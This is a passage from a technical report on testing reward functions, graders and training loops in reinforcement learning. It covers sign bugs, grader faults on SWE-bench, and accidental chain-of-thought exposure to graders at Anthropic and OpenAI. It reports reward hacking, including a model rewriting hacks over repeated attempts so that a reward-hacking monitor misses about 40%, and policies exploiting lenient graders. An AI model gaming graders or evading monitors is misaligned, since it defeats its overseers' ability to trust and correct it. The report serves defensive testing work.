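    assert score(1, 200, 2) > score(1, 600, 4)    # A above B
    assert score(1, 600, 4) > score(0, 100, 2)    # B above C
    assert score(0, 100, 2) > score(0, 600, 2)    # C above D
    assert score(1, 1200, 0) > score(0, 10, 0)    # the hard question
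```

The last line fails at the current length coefficient and passes at 0.0004. The order of A to D is a weak test of the KL penalty, because it stays the same if the penalty is missing or if the code adds it instead of subtracting it. With the penalty added, the scores become 0.90, 0.60, 0 and −0.50.

**One term at a time.** Changing a single input while the others stay fixed exposes each term separately.

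```python
def test_one_term_at_a_time():
    base = score(1, 300, 2)
    assert abs(base - score(0, 300, 2) - 1.00) < 1e-9   # correctness
    assert abs(base - score(1, 400, 2) - 0.10) < 1e-9   # 100 more tokens
    assert abs(base - score(1, 300, 3) - 0.05) < 1e-9   # k larger by 1
```

The test checks the size of each change in score as well as its direction. A length penalty 10,000 times too small still lowers the scores of longer answers, so a test of direction alone would pass it.

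Without the KL penalty, the reward ranges from −2 for a wrong response of 2,000 tokens to 0.999 for a correct response of one token. A program can check these limits, and other properties that should always hold, on thousands of random inputs.

```python
import random

def test_random_inputs():
    rng = random.Random(0)
    for _ in range(10_000):
        c, L = rng.randint(0, 1), rng.randint(1, 1999)
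        k = rng.uniform(-20, 60)
        r = score(c, L, k)
        assert -2 <= r + 0.05 * k <= 1        # limits without the penalty
        assert score(c, L + 1, k) < r         # a longer answer scores less
        assert score(1, L, k) >= r            # correctness never hurts
```

How the limit check is written matters if a calculation produces NaN, the value computers use for an undefined result. Any greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false, so the line above fails, as it should. A line asserting that r is not above 1 and not below −2 would pass.

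Random inputs rarely land on the edges of a range. Suppose the code treats an answer that reaches the 2,000-token limit as missing and gives it 0. A wrong answer of that length should score −2, but it now scores higher than every other wrong answer, so a policy that cannot solve a question learns to keep writing until it reaches the limit. In the test above, only about one draw in 2,000 reaches the limit, so 1,000 draws would miss it 61% of the time. A test author can add the smallest and largest permitted values by hand.

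Fixed scores for special cases also need testing. Ziegler and colleagues gave any continuation without a full stop in the right place a fixed reward of −1. On a scale with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, about 16% of ordinary continuations would score below −1 if the scores followed a normal distribution. A policy that would otherwise produce one of these could increase its reward by leaving out the full stop. If the team meant a continuation without the full stop to rank below every complete one, comparing it with a single complete continuation that scored below −1 would have shown that the fixed reward was too high.

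All these tests supply L as a number, so they cannot detect that the surrounding code measures it in characters instead of tokens. At least one known-answer test should start from text with a hand-counted number of tokens and run it through the counting code.

### One update through the real training code

The tests so far don't cover what happens after `reward` returns. The calling code may subtract the result where it should add it, or the loss may lack its minus sign. The advantage calculation preserves a reversed sign. If the code reverses the sign before logging the reward, even the reward curve rises as usual.

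A test for this runs one update and checks which answer it makes more likely. The policy can be tiny, as long as the update uses the same code as the real run.

```python
def test_one_update():
    policy = TwoAnswerPolicy()               # 50% answer A, 50% answer D
    training_step(policy, answers=[A, D])    # the code the real run uses
    assert policy.probability(A) > 0.5
```

With two answers, the advantages are 1 for A and −1 for D. If the policy consists of one adjustable number per answer and the learning rate is 0.1, the probability of A should rise from 50% to about 52.5%. If a sign is reversed anywhere along the path, it falls to 47.5%. A person has to decide that A is better than D, because a test that used the reward model's own ranking would accept a reward model trained on the wrong sign.

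When the test uses a full language model, the two answers should have the same number of tokens, because some losses average over tokens. The test should check the gap between the answers' log-probabilities, since shared weights can move both in the same direction. If the learning rate starts at zero and rises gradually, the first update changes nothing and the test fails even if the reward function is correct.

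A single update from the original model cannot test the KL penalty. The policy and the original are still identical, so k is 0 for every answer and the penalty has no effect, whichever sign it has. A second test has to start from a policy that has already changed. Suppose the original gives two answers 50% each, the policy gives them 80% and 20%, and both answers earn the same reward apart from the penalty. One update should then lower the 80%. If the reading above is right, the 2019 code would have failed the first test and passed this one.

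The table shows the results of the five tests on six faults in the running example. "Order" refers to the ranking of A to D, and "One update" starts from the original model.

| Fault | Known answers | Order | One term at a time | Random inputs | One update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The function adds the length penalty | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| The function adds the KL penalty | Caught | Missed | Caught | Caught | Missed |
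| The length penalty is 10,000 times too small | Caught | Missed | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| L arrives in characters | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| The caller reverses the result | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| The caller clips the result to between −0.5 and 0.5 | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The update test checks direction along the whole path, but it can't measure magnitudes. For example, it misses a length penalty with the wrong sign, because correctness outweighs the penalty and A still beats D. None of the tests catch the clipping fault in the last row, which makes a correct answer of 200 tokens worth the same as one of 300. To catch it, a test has to record the value that reaches the advantage calculation for answer A and compare it with 0.70.

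To check a reward's timing, the test uses the same recording to add up everything the policy receives over one complete episode, then compares the sum with R. Some training code assigns rewards token by token, and it can mistakenly apply a once-per-answer penalty at every token. If the code subtracts 0.001 times the length so far after each token of answer B, the total penalty is 180.3 instead of 0.60.

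A refactor allows a stronger check because the team can compare the new code with the old instead of working out the right answer. The team runs both versions on the same batch with the same random seed and compares the rewards, loss and updated weights. Any difference beyond rounding needs an explanation. This check would very likely have caught the 2019 bug, but it misses any fault the new code inherited from the old.

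### Five defects in a charging benchmark

Faults of scale and timing can last longer than a reversed sign, because training still moves in roughly the right direction. In *Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks*, Moumni, Alaoui and Kiouach (2026) describe five defects they found in their own software, although its simulations had finished normally and produced plausible results. The benchmark compares five methods, three of them based on reinforcement learning, for assigning electric vehicles to charging stations in simulated traffic in Rabat and Tangier. The researchers counted a defect as confirmed only if they had stated an invariant, traced a violation of it to specific code, reproduced the defect in a minimal example, and written a fix with its own test.

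| Defect | Mechanism | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Shared random numbers | Station failures and the learning methods drew from one random generator, at different rates | Failure counts differed in all 42 pairs of runs that should have matched |
| Misplaced clipping | The calling code limited rewards to between −2 and 1 even with that feature switched off | Not measured |
| Double scaling | The code divided a distance by a maximum twice | A term with a weight of 1 could contribute at most 0.0001 |
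| Repeated penalty | The code counted and penalised a rejected vehicle at every one-second step | Up to 125 times too many rejections |
| Missing inputs | The documentation listed 17 inputs to the network, and the code supplied 13 | Choices differed in about 16% of 499 test situations |

The double scaling happened because the code gave the reward function a distance in the wrong units. The learning methods that used neural networks received the distance to a station as a number between 0 and 1, and the code passed that number to a reward function that expected metres and divided by 10,000. In Rabat, where the first maximum was 6,500 metres, the penalty for a detour of 3,250 metres should have been 0.325. The code turned the distance into 0.5 and then into a penalty of 0.00005. The other active terms had weights between 1.5 and 5, so the detour had almost no effect on the reward at the end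 of a charging trip. A unit test of the reward function would have passed, because whoever wrote the test would have supplied metres. A third learning method, which stored its values in a table, received metres and kept the full penalty, so the benchmark compared methods with different objectives.

The repeated penalty is the timing fault. In one set of 55 episodes, the code recorded an average of 9,402 rejections per episode for 75 vehicles, or about 125 per vehicle. The true overcount was higher, because only vehicles that asked for a charge could be rejected. Across four of the methods, the average number of rejections per vehicle was 94 to 103 in Rabat and 9 to 13 in Tangier. Each extra count also added a negative example to the learning methods' training data, so congested periods filled that data with near-copies of one event.

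The audit measures the size of the faults much better than their harm. Moumni and colleagues could not isolate how the clipping, the double scaling or the repeated penalty affected the trained policies. They ran 56 new simulations to study the shared random numbers. The sequence of station failures differed in all 28 matched pairs, but separating the generators did not detectably change the conclusion of the earlier comparison. With only seven random seeds per setting, they could have missed a modest effect.

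They turned the experience into eight checks, none of which needs a full rerun:

| Check | Condition for passing |
|---|---|
| Random numbers | Two methods with the same seed meet identical events |
| Feature switches | With a feature off, every part of it is off |
| Units | A known raw input gives a reward term within a stated interval |
| Events and steps | A condition that lasts many steps counts once |
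| Inputs | The documented, supplied and expected numbers of inputs agree |
| Same objective | On one fixed example, every method's reward has the same active terms |
| Clean baseline | With the feature off, results match a stored copy from before the change |
| Repeat after repairs | Every fix comes with its own small test |

The checklist was derived from the five original defects, so they cannot count as successes for it. The team tested it better later, when they used the checks while rebuilding the benchmark and found two new faults. One was a badly formatted list of permitted actions, which crashed the program when a station filled up, so the team would have found it anyway. The other raised no error. Vehicles that had finished charging never left, and the stations stayed exactly full through 585 consecutive episode records. The team found this fault by comparing the program's own counts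 with direct readings from the simulator.

The checks missed three other faults, which the team found by general inspection. In the first, parallel worker processes reloaded an unfiltered configuration and ran three traffic periods instead of the planned one. The second left a results file without its header row, and the third corrupted the test software's output. The checklist covers rewards, randomness and inputs, but these faults were in the surrounding software.

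None of the eight checks runs an update to see which way the policy moves. They would catch a reversed sign in the calling code only if a change introduced it and the stored copy for the clean baseline included that code. The evidence comes from a single project, whose own developers did the audit, so it doesn't show how common such defects are elsewhere. The project's public archive still lacks runnable tests for several of the checks, and the "same objective" check has no numerical threshold for how similar the rewards must be.

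### When a reversed objective is worse than a random one

A reward that gives every text the same score does not change the policy. In the example with three continuations, the probability of the explicit one would stay at 1%. A random reward might raise or lower that probability, with no tendency either way. The reversed reward raises it to 90%, because it contains all the information that the team collected about which texts are bad. A reward model that recognises the worst output more accurately will therefore, when reversed, steer the policy towards that output more reliably.

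The harm from a reversed sign depends on which outputs the reward function normally scores lowest. If only the term c were reversed in the running example, the policy would learn to give wrong answers. It would be useless, but it would have no incentive to seek out dangerous answers, because c treats all wrong answers alike. The 2019 labelling instructions had singled out a particular kind of offensive content for low ratings, so the policy trained with the reversed sign learned to produce that content.

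Some writers also worry that a much more powerful AI system with an accurate picture of human values and a reversed sign would deliberately produce what people dread most, which could be worse than extinction. The forum question *likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug* cites the 2019 bug as evidence against the view that such a disaster would take "some form of negative miracle".

The 2019 bug supports only part of that argument. It shows that a policy can stay coherent after a reversal and that a fault can last a whole run, but not that a reversal is hard to notice. If 90% of a policy's output is explicit, someone who reads two random samples has a 99% chance of seeing at least one explicit text. The fault lasted because nobody was looking, and OpenAI suggested letting any labeller stop the run. For the worst case, the reversal would have to go unnoticed until the system could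 do serious damage, or happen after release. A reversed sign in a system still learning basic skills would more often leave it unable to do anything useful.

### Designs that make a reversal harmless

Testing lowers the chance of a reversal, but designers can also choose an objective whose reversal would do limited damage. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, proposes this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad, human-level or greater ability. He defines a hyperexistential risk as the risk of an outcome worse than everyone dying quickly. He argues that one small error could make a system built to maximise V, a complete and exact statement of human values, maximise −V instead. He thinks designers can stay well away from such outcomes because most faulty goals would kill people rather than lead to something worse.

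He first considers a decoy. The designers replace V with

U = V + W

where W makes some meaningless event the worst thing that can happen, such as the existence of a piece of paper with a particular code written on it. A system with U reversed would fill the world with such papers, which is still a catastrophe but involves no deliberate cruelty.

The example with three continuations shows how a decoy would work in training. Suppose the original model writes a harmless stock phrase 1% of the time, taken from the neutral continuation's share, and the team gives that phrase a reward of −5. Under the reversed objective −r − βk, the best policy writes the phrase 98% of the time and the explicit continuation 2% of the time. The model must already write the phrase sometimes. If the phrase's original probability were one in a trillion, a run of 2 million episodes, the length of the 2019 runs, would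 almost certainly never produce it, so training could not reinforce it.

Yudkowsky rejects the simple decoy for a different reason. An AGI could work out that the bizarre event is likely only because it appears in W, and would then have a motive to leave W out of any successor it designs. He suggests choosing an event that would happen occasionally anyway, with a weight low enough that the system puts little effort into preventing it. The objection applies to a system that can change its own goals, not to a policy whose reward comes from code it cannot edit.

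A more immediate weakness is that the decoy works only if the error reverses the entire sum. If it reverses only V, the system maximises −V + W, so it avoids the decoy and still seeks the worst outcome. In the example, the explicit continuation returns to 90%. The 2019 bug shows that the terms of an objective can change sign separately.

Yudkowsky prefers to leave out the information that would make a reversal especially harmful. An early AGI would do limited tasks, avoid side effects its operators had not approved, and hold no description of what people consider worse than death. If it learned from labelled examples, the labellers would give the same "bad" label to death and to anything worse. Reversing the sign could not then single out outcomes worse than death, because the objective would not distinguish them from death.

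In the small example, suppose the team gives the explicit continuation the same reward as the neutral one, 0 instead of −3. Under the reversed objective, the explicit continuation then has a probability of 2% instead of 90%. But under the correct objective, its probability rises from 0.0005% to 0.2%, about 400 times as much, because the reward no longer discourages it more than the neutral one. The team loses some protection on every normal run to guard against a rare fault that a test of one update can catch. For a language model in training, the test seems the better choice. Equal rewards might be better for a system where the effects of a reversal could not be undone.

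In the comments under Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, a copy of the same article, readers raise the related objection that a system that cannot tell death from something worse would treat the two as equal when forced to choose between them. They also object that it would refuse a severely ill person who begged to die.

An objection in another comment is that such a system might be unable to learn values at all. Preferences are comparisons, so learning that people like being free of pain means learning that they dislike pain. The 2019 run supports this objection. Its labellers only picked the best of four continuations and never ranked the bad ones against each other, yet the reward model learned enough about explicit text for the policy trained on the reversed reward to produce it.

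## Testing what a grader rewards and what it can see

The tests in the previous section gave the reward function a value for c, correctness. In a real run, c comes from the grader, so a reward function that handles c correctly still passes on the grader's mistakes. Before using a grader's scores in training, a team can run the grader on answers whose quality is already known and check that it receives only the inputs the specification permits.

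### Known good and known bad answers

The team collects a set of answers, labels each one by hand and runs the grader on all of them. The set needs correct answers in several styles, wrong answers, an empty answer and, if the policy writes software, a program that does nothing. The table compares a grader that reads the first number in an answer with one that reads the last, using the question "What is 12 × 15?" and the reference answer 180.

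| Submitted answer | Right verdict | First-number grader | Last-number grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| 12 × 10 + 12 × 5 = 180 | Accept | **Reject** | Accept |
| 180, which is 15 rows of 12 | Accept | Accept | **Reject** |
| 190 | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 180? No, 190 | Reject | **Accept** | Reject |
| 190, or possibly 180 | Reject | Reject | **Accept** |
| (empty) | Reject | Reject | Reject |

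Both graders wrongly reject one of the three good answers and wrongly accept one of the four bad ones. Switching a grader from the first number to the last only changes which answers it gets wrong. A safer rule is to have the policy put its final answer in a marked place and to reject anything there except a single number.

An empty answer is worth testing on every question in the data, because the grader may wrongly reward it on only a few. For example, the code that extracts a number from an answer may return null when it finds none. If one reference answer is written as "one half", the code returns null for the reference too. The two nulls match, and the policy earns full reward on that question for writing nothing.

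A test of a grader should count wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately, because they harm training differently. Suppose a policy answers 2% of a set of hard questions correctly. A grader that always returns 0 is then 98% accurate but useless. A grader that accepts every correct answer and 5% of the wrong ones is about 95% accurate, but it rewards wrong answers on 4.9% of the questions and correct answers on only 2%, so 71% of the answers it rewards are wrong. With a grader that rejects 5% of the correct answers and accepts no wrong ones, every rewarded answer is correct, and the policy loses only a little of its reward.

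When the grader is a language model, the bad answers should include persuasive ones. Anthropic ran a similar test on an automatic monitor that looks for reward hacking in training episodes. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on its model Claude Mythos Preview reports that the monitor flagged about 90% of a set of realistic hacks often enough to count them as severe. The hacks it did not detect reliably included a wrong answer stated so confidently that a grader model accepted it, and others that involved completing only the part of a task that would be graded.

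Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite hacks that the monitor had caught reliably. None fell below the threshold for a severe issue after a single rewrite, but about 40% did when Mythos Preview had up to 50 attempts and could see the monitor's reasoning between rounds. Anthropic considers the second setting unrealistically harsh because it does not train its models against the monitor. But a policy is trained against its grader and rewarded for whatever the grader accepts. A good score on a fixed list of bad answers is therefore weak evidence of how the grader will handle the answers a policy finds later.

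### Checking the order of score thresholds

Some graders use a series of thresholds to award partial credit, and a program can check whether those thresholds make sense. In *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used language models to generate 848 small training tasks from 60 existing ones. In each task, the policy has to build a machine-learning model and submit its predictions. Language models also wrote the data, the scoring script and the thresholds, so these parts might not agree.

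Let s₁ be the most demanding threshold, s_k the easiest, and s_sample the score of a dummy submission containing random predictions. When a higher score is better, the software keeps a task only if

s₁ > s₂ > … > s_k and s₁ > s_sample

When a lower score is better, every sign is reversed. The software discards any task that fails. A script that treats a higher error rate as better would fail, because its thresholds would be in the wrong order.

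The printed rule compares the dummy submission only with the hardest threshold, so it can miss easier thresholds that are set too low. Suppose the four thresholds are 0.90, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40, and random predictions score 0.55. The task passes the check, although random predictions beat the two easiest thresholds. The system gives a policy up to 0.1 for correct formatting, 0.3 for a valid file, and 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 for passing the four thresholds from easiest to hardest. Random predictions would therefore earn up to 0.7 out of 1 instead of the intended 0.4. Requiring even the easiest threshold to exceed the dummy submission's score (s_k > s_sample) prevents this.

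Zhou and colleagues also ran each scoring script on the dummy submission and sent any runtime error back to the language model for repair. This catches crashes, but not scripts that calculate the wrong quantity. To check the tasks as a whole, they had four models of known relative ability attempt 64 of them, and the strongest model won most often, as expected. This comparison would expose a mostly broken set of tasks, but a few faulty ones would hardly change the ranking.

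### How often expert-written tests are wrong

For programming tasks, the grader is usually a suite of tests. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, takes its problems from real changes to open-source Python projects and has two sets of tests for each problem. The first set must fail on the original code and pass after a correct fix. The second must pass both before and after, to show that the fix broke nothing else. The first set also serves as a do-nothing check, because unchanged code fails it. The fix that the project's programmers wrote serves as a known good answer.

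In 2024 OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of 138 of the 500, chosen because the company's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 82 of them (59.4%). Those 82 make up 16% of the whole set, and the 362 problems outside the audit may also have faults.

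The tests for 35.5% of the audited problems required a particular implementation. In one case, they imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used any other name failed. The tests for another 18.8% checked for behaviour that the description did not specify. For example, one description covered a single bug in a mathematics library, but the tests covered all three bugs that the original change had fixed. With both kinds of fault, the original fix passes and the unchanged code fails, so the two built-in checks miss the fault. Detecting it requires a second correct solution, written by someone who has not seen the first.

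OpenAI's audit covered problems that a model often failed, so it was well suited to finding tests that reject correct solutions. It would rarely have included tests that accept incomplete work, because those make the model appear to succeed. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* gives some evidence on these wrong acceptances from SWE-bench Pro, the successor that the company had recommended. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final judgment. Five engineers per task also reviewed them independently.

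| Finding, as a share of the 731 tasks | Agents with a researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken in some way | 27.4% | 34.1% |
| Main fault: tests that let incomplete work pass | 4.1% | 9.4% |

OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation. The agents found most of what the engineers found, but they labelled less than half as many tasks as too lenient. A team that uses AI agents to audit its graders should therefore be wary if the agents report few wrong acceptances. The best model had passed 80.3% of the tasks, more than the 72.6% that the agents did not flag, so it must have passed some tasks that both reviews called broken.

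A model may have passed a test because the test was lenient or because the model already knew what a strict test required. OpenAI found an example of the second case in SWE-bench Verified, where a test required a parameter called `edit_only` that was not in the task description. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and the software version that had introduced it.

### What carries over to training

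Both benchmarks evaluate finished models and do not supply training rewards. Their error rates come from particular collections of open-source changes, and OpenAI selected the problems it examined, so neither 16% nor 30% is an estimate for a training set. The causes of the errors are more likely to apply to training sets. Tests written to confirm one change make poor general graders whether they are used to measure a model or train it, and a training set of many thousands of tasks is unlikely to get five engineers per task.

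Before training Mythos Preview, Anthropic checked the training environments (the tasks and their grading code) for exploitable rewards and for conflicts between instructions and reward. It found and fixed numerous faults, but the model still trained on some problematic environments that were not caught in time. Anthropic has not measured what share of faults this process finds.

A faulty test gives a wrong score in an evaluation, but in training its effect also depends on the policy's other answers to the same task. If the test for `get_annotation` rejects all eight answers in a group, every advantage is zero and the group wastes only computing time. If one of the eight happens to use the required name, it gets an advantage of 2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each. The update then makes those seven less likely, even though some may be good solutions. A test that accepts incomplete work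 rewards the policy for stopping early.

### Reasoning that reached the reward

A grader that scores its input perfectly can still be given the wrong input. Many recent language models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), before they answer. Developers and outside researchers read this text for signs that a model is misbehaving. The text may become less reliable as evidence if it affects the reward, so Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried to prevent that. In 2026, both companies disclosed that some of it had been included in the reward. This report classes these as wiring errors because the code passed a forbidden field to a grader that may otherwise have worked as intended.

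Anthropic disclosed the smaller of its two errors first. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, reported that the reward had taken account of the model's reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes. These episodes came disproportionately from later in training, and in all of them a simulated user asked for a long report on a topic related to misuse.

Two months later, in the update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed a much larger error. Reward code could read the reasoning in about 8% of that model's reinforcement-learning episodes. That code sometimes included preference models, which score text as a person might. The affected episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

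The February document mentioned only the smaller error for Opus 4.6, which suggests that the larger one went unnoticed through that model's training and release. Anthropic described the extent of the error but not when or how it was discovered. According to the update, the company identified errors, including some in its training process, while developing Mythos Preview. Readers' comments under a forum copy of *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* state that the error also affected 7.8% of episodes for Claude Opus 4.7 and a smaller share for Opus 4.8.

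*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a post from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, describes a third case, in which the reasoning of the older Claude Opus 4 also reached the systems that judged it. The cause seems to have been that Anthropic had not decided whether to prevent this. The code broke no written rule, because there was none, so the fault lay in the specification. A column of permitted inputs, like the one in the running example, would have forced Anthropic to decide.

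At OpenAI, language models that graded transcripts could see the reasoning of the models in training. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's investigation of the incident. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking, for which the faulty grader scored 1.5% of episodes. OpenAI found the fault after it built an automatic detector for this kind of exposure and ran it on past training runs. The fault therefore went unnoticed during those runs, and it affected models that OpenAI released.

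### How much harm the exposure did

Anthropic does not know whether the larger error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but considers some effect plausible. It concluded that the errors in its processes posed no significant safety risk at this level of capability, but that the same rigour would not be enough for more capable models. Redwood Research argues that the error significantly lowers confidence in the model's reasoning as evidence, though it acknowledges that Anthropic's risk assessment does not rely much on that reasoning. It also argues that similar failures in a more powerful system could be fatal. One Redwood author guesses that other features of Anthropic's training have shaped the reasoning more than these accidents did.

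One reader of the forum copy objected that the exposure may have done no harm, because the reward for an office task depends on whether the model completed the task, not on what it wrote beforehand. This is plausible when the grader is a program that inspects a finished spreadsheet. Other readers replied that a preference model could well give lower scores to reasoning that mentions cheating, and Anthropic's statement that preference models were involved in some cases supports them. According to another comment, which cites Anthropic's documentation for Opus 4.8, that model's lower exposure made no significant difference to tests of how well monitors can follow what it is doing. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 probably differ in other ways too, so the comparison is only weak evidence that the exposure was harmless.

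OpenAI had more evidence. According to Redwood Research, the company compared graders that could read the reasoning with graders that could not, and found no easily measurable difference in their rewards. A score for how informative the reasoning is to a monitor stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but it did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking. It concluded that the exposure was unlikely to have had substantial effects.

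Redwood Research mostly agrees, and says the evidence removed about 80% of the concern it would otherwise have had. Its main reservation is about small effects. If the faulty grader reacted to the reasoning in only one of every thousand episodes it scored, that would be 0.0015% of all episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking (the review's figure is ten times too high). OpenAI's comparison of graders could not have detected an effect that small, and Redwood Research thinks a training run may be large enough for it to matter. It tentatively puts the probability that the exposure removed signs of misalignment from the models' reasoning at about 3%. The review relies partly on claims for which OpenAI did not publish the evidence, and its author says it would not convince a reader who assumed that the company had reported selectively.

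### Changing only the forbidden field

The direct test for this kind of error is to take a recorded episode, change only the field that the grader must not use, and score the episode again. Redwood Research suggests doing this at scale, with random episodes and altered reasoning. For the running example, the test might look like this:

```python
def test_reasoning_does_not_affect_c():
    for episode in recorded_episodes:
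        changed = copy.deepcopy(episode)
        changed.reasoning = "I could not solve this, so I am guessing."
        assert correctness(changed) == correctness(episode)
```

Here `correctness` has to stand for the whole path from a stored episode to c, including the code that assembles the grader's input. If the test's author assembles that input by hand and leaves out the reasoning, the test passes whether or not the real code includes it.

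The test compares c instead of the total reward R because R may legitimately depend on the reasoning. The specification counts reasoning tokens in L and includes their probabilities in k. The replacement text should be something a grader would react to if it could read it, because a grader might score two bland paragraphs the same even if it saw both. To confirm that the test can fail, the team can pass the reasoning to the grader once and check that the assertion stops the test.

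With a program as grader, the two scores must be identical. A language model may score the same text differently each time, so the team first scores unchanged episodes twice to measure this noise, then asks whether changing the reasoning shifts the average score by more than the noise would. Suppose scores run from 0 to 10 and repeated scores of one episode have a standard deviation of 1 point. The number of episodes needed for an 80% chance of detecting a shift of δ points, at the usual 5% significance level, is about

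n = 2 × (2.8 / δ)²

Detecting an average shift of half a point takes 63 episodes, each scored once in each version. Redwood Research describes a grader whose scores are mostly unaffected by the reasoning but shift by one point in 1% of cases. If all those shifts go in the same direction, the average shift δ is 0.01 and n is about 157,000 episodes. Scoring each version several times and averaging would reduce the noise, but the total amount of scoring would be similar.

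The comparison of OpenAI's graders had a similar limit. A grader with access to the reasoning and one without it agreed about as often as two graders without access whose instructions were worded slightly differently. If rewording alone changed 3% of verdicts, which Redwood Research considers plausible, an extra 1% caused by the reasoning could go unnoticed. For the same reason, OpenAI's faulty grader might have passed a field-substitution test even though it was receiving text it should never have had.

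A more sensitive test checks the grader's input instead of its score. The team inserts a unique string, such as a random 20-letter word, into the reasoning of each test episode, then searches everything the software sends to the grader for that string. Noise in the grader's scores does not affect this test, and a single match proves that the reasoning reaches the grader, even if the grader ignores it. The search fails if the code summarises or translates the reasoning before passing it on, because the string disappears while the reasoning may still influence the score. Substitution can still detect that influence.

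### Auditing random reward inputs

Both tests require someone to have named the forbidden field in advance. A person who reads the exact text that reaches the grader may also notice faults that nobody had thought of, such as a reference answer to another question or a truncated document. Redwood Research argues that an audit of 100 random reward inputs would probably have exposed Anthropic's larger error. The detection formula from the first section gives the chance for each known share:

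| Error | Share of episodes | Chance that 100 random episodes include one | Episodes for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, larger error (Mythos Preview) | 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| OpenAI (GPT-5.4 Thinking) | 1.5% | 78% | 199 |
| Anthropic, smaller error (Opus 4.6) | 0.01% | 1% | 29,956 |

The 0.01% share in the last row is an upper limit, so the real chance was below 1%. No one will read 30,000 transcripts to find a fault that rare, but a program could search them for a planted string in minutes.

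Redwood Research's 99.98% estimate assumes that someone has told the auditor that the grader must not receive reasoning. Otherwise, the auditor has almost no chance of recognising the fault, even with a larger sample, because reasoning in a grader's input does not look like a mistake and some teams supply it on purpose.

Sampling by type of task makes rare faults easier to find. All the episodes affected by Anthropic's smaller error involved requests for long reports on misuse-related topics, a tiny part of the training data. If the error affected 30% of the episodes of that type, reading ten of them would give a 97% chance of finding it, while reading 100 episodes drawn from the whole run would give a 1% chance. A team with 300 types of task would have to read 3,000 episodes to cover each type this way, but running one automated substitution test per type would take very little work.

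Redwood Research points out that before the first run, a team may not yet have a representative sample of its environments to audit. An audit during one model's training can still protect the next model. Redwood also suggests looking more closely at the most influential parts of training, possibly including the end, where the smaller error was concentrated.

### What prevention might have cost

Redwood Research estimates that it would have taken one person a few hours to notice the larger error during the training of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and a couple of weeks to build a process that caught faulty environments fairly reliably before training. Redwood is an outsider and introduces these estimates as wild speculation. They also depend on its guess that the error happened because many groups were writing environments in parallel and no one was responsible for checking that every environment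 hid the model's reasoning from the grader.

The guess probably underestimates the full effort. It was made after the leaked field was known, while a team working in advance has to guard every forbidden field. It also covers only building the process, not maintaining it as groups add environments or investigating its false alarms. A commenter on the forum copy makes a similar claim more confidently, calling this a solved problem in ordinary software development, where automatic tests of the whole system run before every release.

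Even if the estimate is ten times too low, the work would take less than half a year of one person's time, which would cost little compared with training a leading model. OpenAI's scan of its past runs shows that automatic detection is feasible, although Redwood Research's review does not give the scan's cost. The two kinds of test described above also need little code. Most of the effort would go into routing every group's episodes to the grader through one shared path, so that a single test covers them all.

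## Testing the training loop on one batch and in small runs

The training loop, the code that turns a batch of scored answers into new weights, can contain errors even when the reward is correct. The one-update test described earlier checks only the direction of a single step, so it can pass even if the optimiser fails to update a whole layer. Checks on one batch of data find many such faults in seconds. Short runs of increasing size can then reveal faults that appear only with more steps, a larger model or real data.

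### Five checks on one batch

An untrained classifier should give each of its C classes a probability of about 1/C. Its loss should start close to −ln(1/C) = ln C, which is 2.30 for 10 classes and 10.82 for a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A much higher loss means the model's first predictions are confident and wrong, for example because the weights in its last layer are too large. A much lower loss suggests a mistake in the averaging. If the loss mask hides half the tokens but the code divides by all of them, the loss for the 50,257-token vocabulary starts at about 5.41.

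A pretrained language model's loss should start far below ln C. The wrongly loaded copy of gpt-oss-20b in the first section started at 17.08, the loss of a uniform guess among 26 million tokens. Language models have far smaller vocabularies, so this loss was suspicious even without the correct value for comparison.

The second check is that every layer the run should train has a gradient after one batch. If the software computed no gradient for a layer, either the model never used that layer or something cut its connection to the loss. A gradient of exactly zero is less conclusive, because many sound models start some of their layers at zero. In GRPO, the test batch also needs answers with different scores, or every advantage is zero.

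The optimiser works from a list of weights that it receives when the program creates it. If a programmer replaces the model's last layer after that point, the list still contains the discarded layer, and the new one keeps its random starting values. The loss can fall anyway because the other layers adapt. A few lines of code can compare the optimiser's list with the model's:

```python
def test_optimiser_coverage():
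    covered = {id(p) for g in optimiser.param_groups for p in g["params"]}
    for name, p in model.named_parameters():
        if p.requires_grad:                  # the run should train it
            assert id(p) in covered, name

def test_examples_are_independent():
    model.eval()                             # switch off random dropout
    changed = batch.clone()
    changed[0] = batch[1]                    # replace the first example
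    before, after = model(batch), model(changed)
    assert torch.allclose(before[1:], after[1:], atol=1e-6)
```

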